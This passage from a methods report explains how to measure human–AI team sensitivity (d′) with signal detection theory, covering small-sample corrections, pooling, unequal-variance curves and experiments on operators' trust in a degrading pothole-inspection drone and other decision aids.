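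The perfect score on six images has an estimated d′ of 2.25. The formula gives a standard error of 1.36 and an interval from −0.4 to 4.9, which includes both guessing and near-perfect performance. But the formula is an approximation meant for large samples, so it isn't trustworthy for six images. Suero and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 20 to 80 trials of each type, repeating each of 72 conditions 100,000 times. The formula did well when d′ was 1 or less. In the worst conditions, with a d′ of 3, a non-neutral criterion and 30 trials of each type, it overestimated the variance by about 140%. Miller's exact method was never wrong by more than 18%, and Suero and colleagues recommend it for all conditions. Their paper includes the R code.

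The exact method uses the binomial distribution to find the probability of every possible number of hits, from none to all. It then converts each count to a z-value, after any correction, and calculates the variance of those values. Repeating these steps for false alarms gives a second variance, and the sum of the two is the variance of d′. For the six images, the standard error with the log-linear rule is 0.66, about half the approximate figure (own calculation).

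That smaller figure reflects how many of the estimates are at the ceiling, not greater precision. An interval is more informative, and Miller's method can provide one. Its lower limit is the true d′ at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For a perfect score on six images and a neutral criterion, that limit is about 0.2. There is no sensible upper limit, because a perfect score becomes more likely as the true d′ rises, so the tester can conclude only that the inspector was probably not guessing.

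The simple formula is good enough for larger samples. Miller found its intervals quite accurate for d′ up to 2.5 with more than 50 to 100 trials of each type.

### Averaging people or pooling their counts

When each participant judges only a few items, researchers can pool everyone's counts and calculate a single d′. A hundred people judging six images each would supply 200 judgements of images with potholes and 400 of images without, and the ceiling would no longer matter. But pooling mixes people with different criteria, which lowers d′.

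The strict and lenient inspectors from the first section's table, who both had a d′ of about 2, show how much. If they judge equal numbers of items, their pooled hit and false-alarm rates are 0.74 and 0.26, which give a d′ of 1.28 (own calculation). Neither inspector is anywhere near that bad. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling only people who have similar criteria and similar sensitivity. (Pooling across a change in the aid's reliability mixes unlike data in the same way.)

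Averaging individual d′ values avoids this problem, and here it would give the right answer of about 2. But the correction biases every individual estimate, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that bias, so a thousand participants with six images each would give a very precise but wrong average. Averaging is the better choice when each person judges enough items, say 50 of each type, but neither method is good when each person judges six.

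The interval for an average d′ can be based on the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the number of people, because the spread between people already includes the chance error in each person's estimate. The standard-error formula for pooled counts assumes independent decisions with the same underlying rates, but one person's decisions all depend on that person's eyesight and caution. One solution is to bootstrap by person, which means repeatedly drawing participants at random with replacement and recalculating the pooled d′ each time.

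Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, are a compromise between the two. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides R functions for calculating individual d′ values with bootstrap intervals, but argues for multilevel models instead. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017, revised 2025) shows how to fit them step by step.

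These models work because signal detection theory can be written as a regression. Let x be +½ for a defective item and −½ for a sound one. Then

z(probability of reporting a defect) = −c + d′ × x

For a defective item this gives z(H) = −c + d′/2, and for a sound item z(F) = −c − d′/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, as before. The intercept of the regression is the criterion with its sign reversed, and the slope is d′. In a hierarchical version, each participant has their own intercept and slope, and the model estimates how these vary across the group. Adding a term that lets the slope differ between good and bad weather gives a direct estimate of the change in d′, with an uncertainty interval.

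A participant with a perfect score needs no correction in such a model. Their six correct answers raise their estimated d′, and the rest of the group's data keep it finite. But if nearly everyone has a perfect score, the estimate depends largely on what the analyst assumed about the group beforehand.

### When the two curves differ in width

All these calculations assume curves of equal width (equal variance), which is easier to defend in some tasks than in others. In Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Each dot had a 52% chance of being blue in a "blue" image and a 52% chance of being orange in an "orange" image. Because the two sets of images mirror each other, there is little reason to expect one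 to be more variable, but potholes and intact road lack this symmetry.

The confidence ratings that test this assumption can take two forms. Participants can rate each image on a short scale, or they can report "defect" or "no defect" and then state their confidence. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach* combines the answer and the confidence into one scale from −100 to +100. Suppose an inspector rates 100 defective and 100 sound images on a four-point scale (invented data):

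| Rating | Defective images | Sound images |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly a pothole | 66 | 7 |
| Probably a pothole | 13 | 9 |
| Probably sound | 10 | 15 |
| Certainly sound | 11 | 69 |

The analyst first counts only "certainly a pothole" as a report, then adds "probably a pothole", then adds "probably sound". This gives three pairs of rates:

| H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
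| 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −1.48 | 1.89 |
| 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.99 | 1.80 |
| 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.23 | −0.50 | 1.72 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F for every possible criterion. Plotting z(H) against z(F) instead gives a line whose slope is the standard deviation of the sound curve divided by that of the defective curve. Here the intercept is about 1.64 and the slope about 0.83, which suggests that the defective curve is about 1.2 times as wide as the sound curve. With only 200 images, however, a true slope of 1 could well produce this result. For studies with several participants, Stanislaw and Todorov recommend testing whether the average logarithm of the slope differs from 0.

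The simple line also depends on whether z(H) is predicted from z(F) or z(F) from z(H), because both values contain chance error. Specialised programs avoid this problem by finding the parameters that make the observed ratings most likely.

If the slope differs from 1, the analyst can report d_a instead of d′. This is the distance between the two averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. With slope b,

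d_a = intercept × √[2/(1 + b²)]

In the example, d_a is 1.78. When b is 1, d_a equals d′. The alternative to d_a is the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation and is 0.90 here. The area is how often the inspector should pick out the defective image when shown one defective and one sound image side by side. It is better to calculate the area from the fitted curve, because joining the points with straight lines usually makes it too small.

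Ratings also make extreme rates easier to handle. Hautus notes that people who have learned to use the whole scale rarely produce extreme rates at every point. The analyst can merge neighbouring categories to remove the extreme rates, often without any correction. But in a road survey where the drone judges some images alone, the team has graded answers for those images only if the software outputs a score.

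As in Theodor's example, ignoring unequal widths makes a change in criterion look like a change in sensitivity. This inspector has a d′ of 1.89 when strict and 1.72 when lenient. If a storm makes people more willing to report potholes, d′ will fall even if they see them just as well as before. Adding participants makes the mistake worse, because it narrows the interval around a difference unrelated to sensitivity.

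Rotello, Masson and Verde's *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008) used large simulations to test measures that need only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, including d′, percentage correct and an index called A′. When used to compare two conditions, the measures were about equally good at detecting real differences, but they often produced far too many false positives. False positives were fewest when the measure's assumptions matched how the data were generated.

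Switching to A′ therefore does not solve the problem. A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates, and many researchers choose it because they believe it requires no assumptions about the curves. *Triangles in ROC Space* (1996) disputes this belief for both A′ and B″, the bias measure usually used with it.

A tester who has only "report" and "pass" decisions can still check how much the result depends on the assumption. With a single pair of rates, the tester can assume a slope b, calculate the intercept as z(H) − b × z(F), and use both to calculate d_a. In the storm example above, d′ fell from 2.18 to 0.93, a drop of 1.24. With an assumed slope of 0.8, d_a falls from 2.13 to 0.92, a drop of 1.21. The conclusion holds because the drop is large and the criterion hardly changed. A drop of 0.2 with a large shift in the criterion might disappear when a different slope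 is assumed.

### Defects that come in degrees

So far we have assumed that every image either contains a pothole or doesn't. Real roads also have shallow dips and cracks that are starting to open, and somebody must decide which of these count as potholes. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) proposed a version of signal detection theory in which an event can be a signal to some degree. In their main example, air traffic control, two aircraft are legally in conflict when they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But a controller in busy airspace may treat a gap of 8 miles as fairly urgent.

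The analyst first gives each item a value s between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is a defect, perhaps based on its measured depth, and gives each response a value r between 0 and 1 for how strongly it reports a defect. The analyst then divides each item among the four outcomes. The hit share is the smaller of s and r, and the correct-rejection share is the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r. Any excess of s over r is a miss, and any excess of r over s is a false alarm. For example, if an item has s = 0.7 and the inspector's response has r = 0.4, the item counts as 0.4 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.3 of a correct rejection. The hit rate is the sum of the hit shares divided by the sum of s, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false-alarm shares divided by the sum of 1 − s. The analyst puts these two rates into the usual formulas for d′ and the criterion.

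Confidence ratings are also graded, but the analyst converts them into a series of yes-or-no decisions about items that are either defective or sound, whereas the fuzzy method keeps the degrees throughout. The fuzzy method suits surveys where severity matters, but the result depends on how the analyst converts depth into s, which may vary between analysts. The standard-error formula above doesn't apply because the fuzzy rates aren't simple proportions of separate decisions, so bootstrapping is a safer way to get an interval.

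### What a report of d′ must state

- The numbers of defective and sound items, hits and false alarms in each condition, for the person alone, the aid alone and the team. Readers can recalculate everything else from these.
- The correction for extreme rates, the number of estimates that had a rate of 0 or 1, and the ceiling that the correction sets.
- Whether d′ is an average of individual values, a value from pooled counts or an estimate from a hierarchical model, and how many people contributed.
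- An interval for each d′ and for any difference between conditions, with the method behind it.
- Whether the analyst tested the equal-variance assumption or only assumed it, with the slope if there were ratings.
- The criterion c, with its formula. Bartlett and McCarley's paper prints a minus sign between the two z-values where there should be a plus, and that version gives −d′/2 instead of c.
- For items that are defective by degrees, the cut-off or the conversion from measured severity to s.

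## Why team d′ falls when conditions worsen

Fog over a road can lower team d′ in three ways. The software may become worse at telling potholes from intact asphalt, the person may become worse at it, or the person may keep relying on the software after it has become the weaker of the two. A better sensor or algorithm addresses the first problem, and a clearer display addresses the second. In the third case, the person can already do the job but relies on the software for too many images.

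### Noisier evidence for the aid or the person

The first two causes follow from the definition of d′:

d′ = (average evidence from defective items − average evidence from sound items) / standard deviation

Suppose the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ is 2. If fog doubles the standard deviation without changing the averages, d′ falls to 2/2, or 1. An unbiased inspector's hit rate then drops from 0.84 to 0.69, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.16 to 0.31.

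The variances of independent noise sources add, so fog must add three times the variance of the original noise to double the standard deviation and halve d′. If the fog adds variance equal to that of the original noise, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 and d′ falls only from 2 to 1.41.

Fog can also reduce contrast, which brings the two averages closer together. Halving the distance between them halves d′ too, but it can produce a different pattern of errors. If an aid has averages at 0 and 2 and a fixed cut-off at 1, and fog lowers the average for potholes to 1, the hit rate drops to 0.50 while the false-alarm rate stays at 0.16. d′ is again 1, but c has moved from 0 to 0.5. An aid that starts to miss more potholes without raising more false alarms may therefore have a contrast problem. A new cut-off would restore the balance between its errors but not its d′.

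The same fog may affect the human and the AI very differently. Okamura and Yamada assumed that people cope better with degraded images, based on studies from before 2020 in which people recognised objects in blurred or noisy images better than the best neural networks did.

The best vision models now match or even outperform human observers on artificially distorted images, according to the benchmark paper *LAION-C* (2025). The best model scored about the same as the best person on images with mosaic, glitch or vertical-line distortions, and far higher on images with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of brightness changes. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) still describes people as typically more accurate on an older set of 12 distortions, though models now beat them on some. People in that older test saw each image for only 200 milliseconds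 before a noise pattern replaced it, so an inspector with several seconds to look would probably do better.

People still seem to be more consistent than models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that human accuracy varied less across types of distortion than model accuracy did. A tester who knows how well an aid performs with blur therefore has little basis for predicting how well it will perform in rain.

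The severity of a condition matters as much as its type. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small vision-language models (models that take both images and text) on 1,000 scenes with simulated fog of known visibility. Accuracy fell from near its clear-weather value to chance within a narrow range of visibility, with the halfway point at 12 to 16 metres, depending on the model. The five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres and changed accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, so a tester who used only that benchmark would have missed the drop.

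Four of the five models also kept a high average internal confidence, between 0.68 and 0.84, when fog cut visibility to about 2 metres and they did no better than guessing. In the drone experiment, an on-screen indicator correctly showed when the automatic inspection had become unreliable, but an indicator based on the confidence of a model like these would have stayed high.

We can no longer assume that the person inspects better than the aid in bad weather, so the separate tests of person and aid should use the kind and severity of degradation that the team will face.

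### What happened in the drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online. The analysis covers the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints within the 8.5-minute time limit. The other 78 had accidentally steered the drone off the route.

The storm began after six checkpoints and cut the drone's reliability from 90% to 50% and its d′ from 1.8 to 0.1. One group got only the reliability indicator. The other four also got a warning, called a trust calibration cue, which was different for each group: a red triangle, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or a text balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue appeared when a participant pressed "Auto" in the storm and had also pressed it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

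The bad-weather results come from checkpoints 10 to 15, so each period covers six images. The table gives the average in good weather, then in the storm.

| Group | People | Manual rate | Team d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 0.15, 0.22 | 1.36, 0.38 | 0.86, 0.60 |
| Red triangle | 18 | 0.11, 0.37 | 1.35, 0.52 | 0.87, 0.62 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 0.20, 0.42 | 1.62, 0.61 | 0.94, 0.65 |
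| Text balloon | 29 | 0.17, 0.63 | 1.39, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.72 |
| Animated drone | 19 | 0.20, 0.37 | 1.40, 0.54 | 0.88, 0.62 |

Without a cue, participants kept sending 78% of the images to a drone that performed close to chance, and the small rise in their manual rate could easily be random variation. The manual rate rose significantly in all four groups with cues, most of all with the text balloon. In the storm, the text group's d′ was significantly higher than the no-cue group's, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

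Manual accuracy did not fall in the storm (0.86, compared with 0.81 before it), which rules out the second cause, at least in these data. Team d′ fell because the drone got worse and participants kept using it.

The six-image averages understate the text balloon's effect. The balloon appeared to 48% of its group at checkpoint 9 but only 7% at checkpoint 15, which suggests that most of the group had switched to manual inspection by the end. The animated drone appeared to 53% of its group at checkpoint 9 and 63% at checkpoint 15. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the text worked best because it mentioned the participant's choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

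The time limit does not explain the manual rate of 0.22, although a manual inspection took longer than "Auto". The goal was 22 checkpoints, and the expected time for each, including the flight there, was 20 seconds with an automatic inspection and 25 with a manual one. On those figures, a participant could inspect 14 of the 22 images by hand and still finish in time (own calculation). Anyone who used "Auto" in good weather could therefore have inspected nearly every storm image by hand.

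### Predicting team d′ from the manual rate

When the person chooses who inspects each image, the team's decisions are a mixture of the person's and the aid's. If m is the manual rate and the choice has nothing to do with what the image shows, the team's rates are

H_team = m × H_person + (1 − m) × H_aid

F_team = m × F_person + (1 − m) × F_aid

and team d′ is z(H_team) − z(F_team), as usual.

For the storm, assume that neither member leans towards "pothole" or "no pothole". A person with an accuracy of 0.86 then has H = 0.86 and F = 0.14. A drone with a d′ of 0.1 has H = 0.52 and F = 0.48. At the no-cue group's manual rate of 0.22,

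H_team = 0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.52 = 0.595

F_team = 0.22 × 0.14 + 0.78 × 0.48 = 0.405

These rates give a team d′ of 0.48 and an accuracy of about 0.59.

The same calculation can separate the causes by changing one factor at a time. The values in this table are this report's own calculations and assume a drone with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 in good weather.

| Situation | Manual rate | Accuracy | Team d′ |
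|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather, no cue | 0.15 | 0.89 | 2.42 |
| Storm changes the drone only | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Manual accuracy also rises from 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Manual rate also rises to that of the no-cue group | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Manual rate rises to that of the text-balloon group | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| Participants inspect every image by hand | 1.00 | 0.86 | 2.16 |

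The failing drone accounts for the whole initial drop in d′, from 2.42 to 0.32. Participants could have recovered most of that by taking over, but without a cue they recovered very little. How an analyst divides the fall between the aid and reliance depends on the starting point. It is clearer to report both the d′ the team achieved and the d′ it would have achieved with the best choice of inspector, which is 2.16 here.

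The predicted accuracies of 0.59 and 0.73 are very close to the reported 0.60 and 0.72. The predicted d′ values of 0.48 and 1.25 are higher than the reported 0.38 and 0.92, probably because of the small-sample ceiling, since each participant's d′ came from only six images. Okamura and Yamada do not name their correction for perfect scores, but the 1/(2N) rule fits well. With two potholes and four sound images per period, the rule would give average estimates of 0.36 and 0.89 for teams with true d′ values of 0.48 and 1.25 (own calculation).

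The rule also fits if the calculation starts from the reported accuracies instead of the manual rates. The third and fourth columns are this report's own calculations and again assume unbiased decisions.

| Group and weather | Reported accuracy | Matching true d′ | Expected average from six images | Reported d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, good | 0.86 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Falling tone, good | 0.94 | 3.11 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
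| No cue, storm | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Text balloon, storm | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

If this is right, the storm lowered d′ more than the published figures suggest. The no-cue group's reported d′ fell by 0.98, but its accuracy implies a fall of about 1.65.

The same ceiling may explain the drone's stated d′ of 1.8, which is too low for an aid that is right 90% of the time. Under the 1/(2N) rule, even a perfect score on these six images gives a d′ of only 1.82.

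To apply the mixing formula, the analyst has to combine the hit and false-alarm rates first and then convert the results to d′, not average the members' d′ values directly. Mixing good decisions with near-random ones lowers d′ more than a weighted average suggests. For the text-balloon group, that average would be 0.63 × 2.16 + 0.37 × 0.1, or 1.40, which is too high.

Team d′ also depends on the aid's bias, not just the aid's d′. If fog makes the drone pass every image, its H and F are both 0. It is then as useless as a drone that flips a coin, and both have a true d′ of 0. Yet at a manual rate of 0.22, team d′ is 0.99 with the drone that passes everything and 0.40 with the coin-flipper (own calculation). The first team finds only 19% of the potholes, against 58% for the second, and its c of about 1.4 shows a strong bias toward passing images. The equal-variance model doesn't describe a mixture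 of two such different inspectors well, so the team's hit and false-alarm rates belong next to its d′.

In other tasks, operators may see the image before they decide who should judge it. They may then keep the images they find easy and leave the rest to the automation, so a single manual rate is no longer enough. The analyst needs separate manual rates for defective and sound items, and each member's hit and false-alarm rates on the items that member judged.

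### The opposite error, under-trust

Under-trust means inspecting by hand when the aid would do better. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested both over-trust and under-trust with 70 new participants and 24 checkpoints. The weather changed every eight checkpoints, going good–storm–good for some groups and storm–good–storm for the others. In good weather, the drone had a reliability of 88% and a d′ of 2.35, which do match in the simple model. In the storm, its reliability was 50% and its d′ was 0.1. Half the groups saw the text balloon, which now also appeared when someone inspected by hand too often in good weather.

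Unlike the first experiment, the follow-up also separately tested people without the drone, with 32 other participants inspecting the images by hand. Their accuracy was 0.83 and their d′ 1.85 in good weather, compared with 0.79 and 1.69 in the storm. If the averages of the two evidence curves stayed the same, that difference in d′ corresponds to about 9% more noise. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially since different people did the two conditions, according to Okamura's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*. By comparison, the drone's d′ fell by more than 95% in the storm.

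| Order of weather | Cue | Manual rate | Team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 0.23, 0.28, 0.26 | 1.67, 1.02, 1.74 |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 0.19, 0.50, 0.22 | 1.46, 1.29, 1.80 |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 0.46, 0.32, 0.63 | 0.53, 1.39, 0.67 |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 0.45, 0.22, 0.71 | 0.88, 1.47, 0.73 |

Once again, groups that started in good weather and saw no cue kept relying on the drone when the storm came. Groups that started in the storm inspected almost half the images by hand. When the weather improved, the manual rate fell significantly only in the group with the cue. The instructions may have encouraged reliance from the start. Okamura reports that participants who began in good weather read that the automatic inspection was "almost perfect, close to 100%", while those who began in the storm read only that it was accurate.

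Under-trust lowered accuracy very little in this experiment. The loss is the share of images that go to the wrong inspector multiplied by the accuracy gap between the two inspectors. In good weather, the drone was right 5 percentage points more often than a person, and the group without cues inspected 32% of the images by hand, so it lost about 1.6 points of accuracy compared with using the drone throughout. In the storm, the person was right 29 points more often than the drone. The group that started in good weather without cues sent 72% of the images to the drone, which lowered its accuracy by about 21 points (own calculations). Under-trust would have lowered accuracy much more in an experiment where the drone had a larger advantage.

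The paper concludes that the cue made performance more robust, because d′ fell significantly in the storm without the cue but not with it. This is weak evidence, because the group with the cue started from a lower d′, and a significant drop in only one group does not show that the drops differ. The two groups' d′ values in the storm, 1.02 and 1.29, differ by about 1.9 standard errors (own calculation). In the thesis, the values are 1.12 and 1.25, a difference that chance could easily produce, and Okamura gives no reason for the change.

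A bigger puzzle in the table is that, without cues, the group that inspected fewer images by hand had the higher d′. The group that met the storm second inspected 28% of the images by hand and had a d′ of 1.02, while the group that met it first inspected 46% and had a d′ of only 0.53. More manual inspection should have meant a higher d′. Beginners' mistakes may explain the low d′ of the group that met the storm first, since those participants had only just started, but they cannot explain the other group's high d′. Even if that group had judged every image it inspected by hand perfectly, a drone with a d′ of 0.1 would have given a team d′ of about 0.8 (own calculation). The simulated drone probably did better than intended on those eight images, or the correction for perfect scores raised the estimates. The drone's actual hits and false alarms in each period would show which explanation is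 correct.

### When the aid advises on every item

A person who sees the aid's advice and then decides cannot hand an image over completely, so there is no manual rate to mix by. The team's decisions are still a mixture, this time of decisions made with right advice and decisions made with wrong advice. If the aid has a hit rate of H_aid, the team's hit rate is

H_team = H_aid × (hit rate after right advice) + (1 − H_aid) × (hit rate after wrong advice)

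The team's false-alarm rate works the same way, where the aid's false-alarm rate is the share of sound items on which its advice is wrong. When the aid gets worse, it gives wrong advice on more items, and people usually do badly on those items.

Kunar's cancer-detection study shows this because it separates the results by the quality of the prompt. In each condition, students without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms for cancer, and a simulated aid could mark a suspicious area with a red box. Of the 100 images with cancer, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. Of the 900 images without cancer, 675 had no box and 225 had one. The aid therefore gave wrong or missing advice on 265 of the 1,000 images.

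In both of Kunar's experiments, d′ was highest with correct prompts, lower with no prompt and lowest with incorrect prompts. Participants also missed the fewest cancers with correct prompts, but they missed more with no prompt than with a box in the wrong place. They were least ready to answer "present" when there was no box. A misplaced box made them readier to do so, which reduced misses but increased false alarms enough to make d′ lowest.

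These values need careful interpretation for two reasons. Images without a cancer had either a wrong box or no box, so the three d′ values are calculated from only two false-alarm rates. Participants also pressed a key for "present" without pointing to the cancer. Someone who believed a misplaced box and never saw the real cancer still scored a hit, so d′ with incorrect prompts may be even lower than it appears.

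The boxes themselves may cause some of the harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that marks on a mammogram capture attention and cover part of the tissue. A wrong verdict shown beside the image might therefore do less harm than a wrong box drawn on it.

Wrong advice can pull team d′ below the person's own, even if the person follows a perfectly sensible rule. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 works with the aid from the first section's illustration (H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, at a base rate of 0.3) and uses the best criterion after each of its verdicts. This gives the following rates (own calculation):

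| Item | After right advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Defective: chance that the person reports it | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Sound: chance that the person reports it | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Team d′ is then about 2.6. Now fog changes the aid's rates to H = 0.60 and F = 0.40, but the person still sees as clearly and trusts the aid as much as before. The four rates in the table stay the same, but the aid is now wrong on 40% of the items instead of 16%. Team d′ drops to about 1.75, which is worse than the person would do alone. If the person knew how poor the aid had become and adjusted both criteria to suit it, team d′ would be about 2.04, slightly better than the person would do alone.

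In practice, people at least partly adjust their reliance on an aid to its reliability. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) had participants detect conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. Compared with working unaided, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. An aid with 75% reliability influenced their choices less than one with 95%. Loft also fitted a model of how evidence builds up before a decision. Participants seemed to count the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence, but mostly treated the less reliable aid's advice as a second opinion.

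That discount limits the damage when people already know the aid's weakness. A warning can help create the discount. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that readers who knew the costs of such an aid beforehand relied on it less and still kept its benefits.

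## How quickly operators notice that the aid has got worse

An operator can discount poor advice only after finding out that it is poor. If an aid gets worse without announcement, the operator keeps relying on it for a while, and team d′ during that time reflects habits formed with the better aid. Later, team d′ reflects whatever adjustment the operator has made, so a single measurement depends on when the tester takes it.

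Suppose an operator leaves the first 20 storm images to the drone (H = 0.52, F = 0.48), then notices that the drone has got worse and inspects the next 20 by hand (H = 0.86, F = 0.14). The expected team d′ is 0.1 for the first 20 images, 2.16 for the next 20, and 0.99 for all 40 (own calculation). A tester would conclude that the storm had ruined the inspection if they measured only the first 20 images, but that it had done almost no harm if they measured only the next 20.

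### What pooling across the change hides

Suppose a team's hit rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a change, and its false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The table shows d′ for windows (runs of consecutive items) that contain different shares of the periods before and after the change. The values are my own calculations and assume the same base rate throughout.

| Share of the window before the change | H | F | d′ |
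|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

With equal numbers of items from each period, the pooled d′ is 1.35, which describes neither period and is lower than the average of the two d′ values, 1.53. Two teams that perform identically to each other, both before and after a change, can also get very different pooled values because the change came earlier for one of them.

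A moving window causes a related problem. If the tester recalculates d′ after each item from the latest 50 items, the window passes through the mixtures in the table in turn. Ten items after the change, d′ is still 1.99, and it takes 50 items to reach 0.51. The tester could therefore see a sudden drop on a graph and think the aid was getting worse gradually.

### How people update their estimate of reliability

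Researchers need to follow adjustment item by item to see how long it takes. Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, did this with a task in which people classified vessels on a sea chart. Participants classified each vessel themselves, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next vessel.

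In one experiment, the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, with one group starting at 95% and the other at 55%. In another, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels and then returned to 90%. Participants misjudged the aid's reliability at first, and a period of low reliability continued to lower their estimates after the aid had improved.

The switch from 90% or 60% to 75% reliability described earlier also comes from Hutchinson and colleagues. Both groups' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards 75% but did not reach it within 80 vessels. Estimates were also lower immediately after a wrong recommendation. In the group that started with the 60% aid, acceptance of the advice followed the aid's true reliability more closely than it followed their own estimates. Asking operators how reliable they think the aid is therefore cannot replace recording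 how they use it.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reanalysed the estimates of 240 participants from these experiments to find out what kind of learning produces the lag. The simplest successful account is the delta rule. After each item, the person moves their estimate r part of the way towards what just happened:

new r = old r + α × (outcome − old r)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. After a change, the average gap between the estimate and the new reliability is multiplied by 1 − α with each item, so closing half the gap takes ln(0.5)/ln(1 − α) items.

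A version with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight conditions and second best in the other. In this version, the person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally answers with the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the person infers that something has changed and answers with the fast one.

The group that started with the 90% reliable aid had an average slow rate of 0.03, fast rate of 0.35 and threshold of 0.31. Suppose someone with these values has both estimates at 0.90 when the aid makes a mistake. The slow estimate falls to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The difference is below the threshold, so the person answers with the slow estimate, 0.87. A second mistake in a row lowers the slow estimate to 0.85 and the fast one to 0.38. The difference now exceeds the threshold, so the person answers with the fast estimate, 0.38. If the aid is right about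 the next item, the fast estimate rises to 0.60, the difference falls below the threshold, and the answer returns to 0.85 (own calculation). A run of errors can therefore lower the person's answer briefly without changing it for long.

The slow rate determines how long the lasting change takes. Its group averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so closing half the gap takes between 17 and 69 items, and closing 90% of it takes between 56 and 229 (own calculation). At a rate of 0.03, closing half the gap takes 23 items and closing 90% takes 76.

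These rates suggest another reason the no-cue group in the drone experiment barely changed its manual rate. Suppose a participant correctly believed that the drone was 90% reliable before the storm cut its reliability to 50%. At a slow rate of 0.03, the participant would need 16 storm images before their estimate fell below 75%, the success rate the instructions gave for manual inspection (own calculation). Okamura and Yamada's bad-weather results cover only the fourth to ninth storm images. Their participants also never saw the right answers, which should slow learning further, although the thunder and the reliability indicator could have prompted a quicker response. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people who did not adjust within nine images would have adjusted within 50.

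People also differ in whether they learn at all. For 83% of participants, one model clearly fitted better than the others. Among these, a model with no learning fitted best for 4% when reliability dropped from 90% to 30%, 26% when it dropped to 50%, and 47% when it dropped to 70%. The groups were small, and some participants may not have been trying. Still, the pattern suggests that many people can miss a moderate loss of reliability altogether.

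Other participants' data fitted a model in which the estimate stays the same until the evidence against it is strong enough, then jumps. Averaging these participants' data produces a smooth curve even if nobody's estimate changed gradually. A tester should therefore look at when each person's reliance changed, as well as the group average.

### Trust and accuracy can both mislead

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they can stay the same when the aid's reliability changes, or move in the wrong direction. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an aid. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by 10 percentage points every 50 images. Participants rated their trust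 every ten images and received no feedback on their answers.

Trust fell in both groups. It started high in the group whose aid was deteriorating and declined only after a delay, as one would expect from slow learning. Trust in the improving aid did not recover even when the aid had become perfect. In a second experiment, where reliability started at 70% instead of 50%, trust did rise with reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust recovers poorly once people have used a very unreliable system.

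Accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both original groups, but it would have done so even if people hadn't noticed the change or adjusted their reliance. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and, when the aid disagrees, switches to its answer 40% of the time, whatever its reliability. If the person's errors and the aid's are independent, the final answers are right 62% of the time with a 50% reliable aid and 82% of the time with a perfect one (own calculation).

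In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 80 participants gave an answer before and after seeing the aid's advice. Reliance was the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about 0.02 per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 0.03 per block in the group whose aid deteriorated. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Over the five steps between 50% and 100% reliability, these slopes amount to a change of only 10 to 15 percentage points in reliance. Trust did not change significantly in either group.

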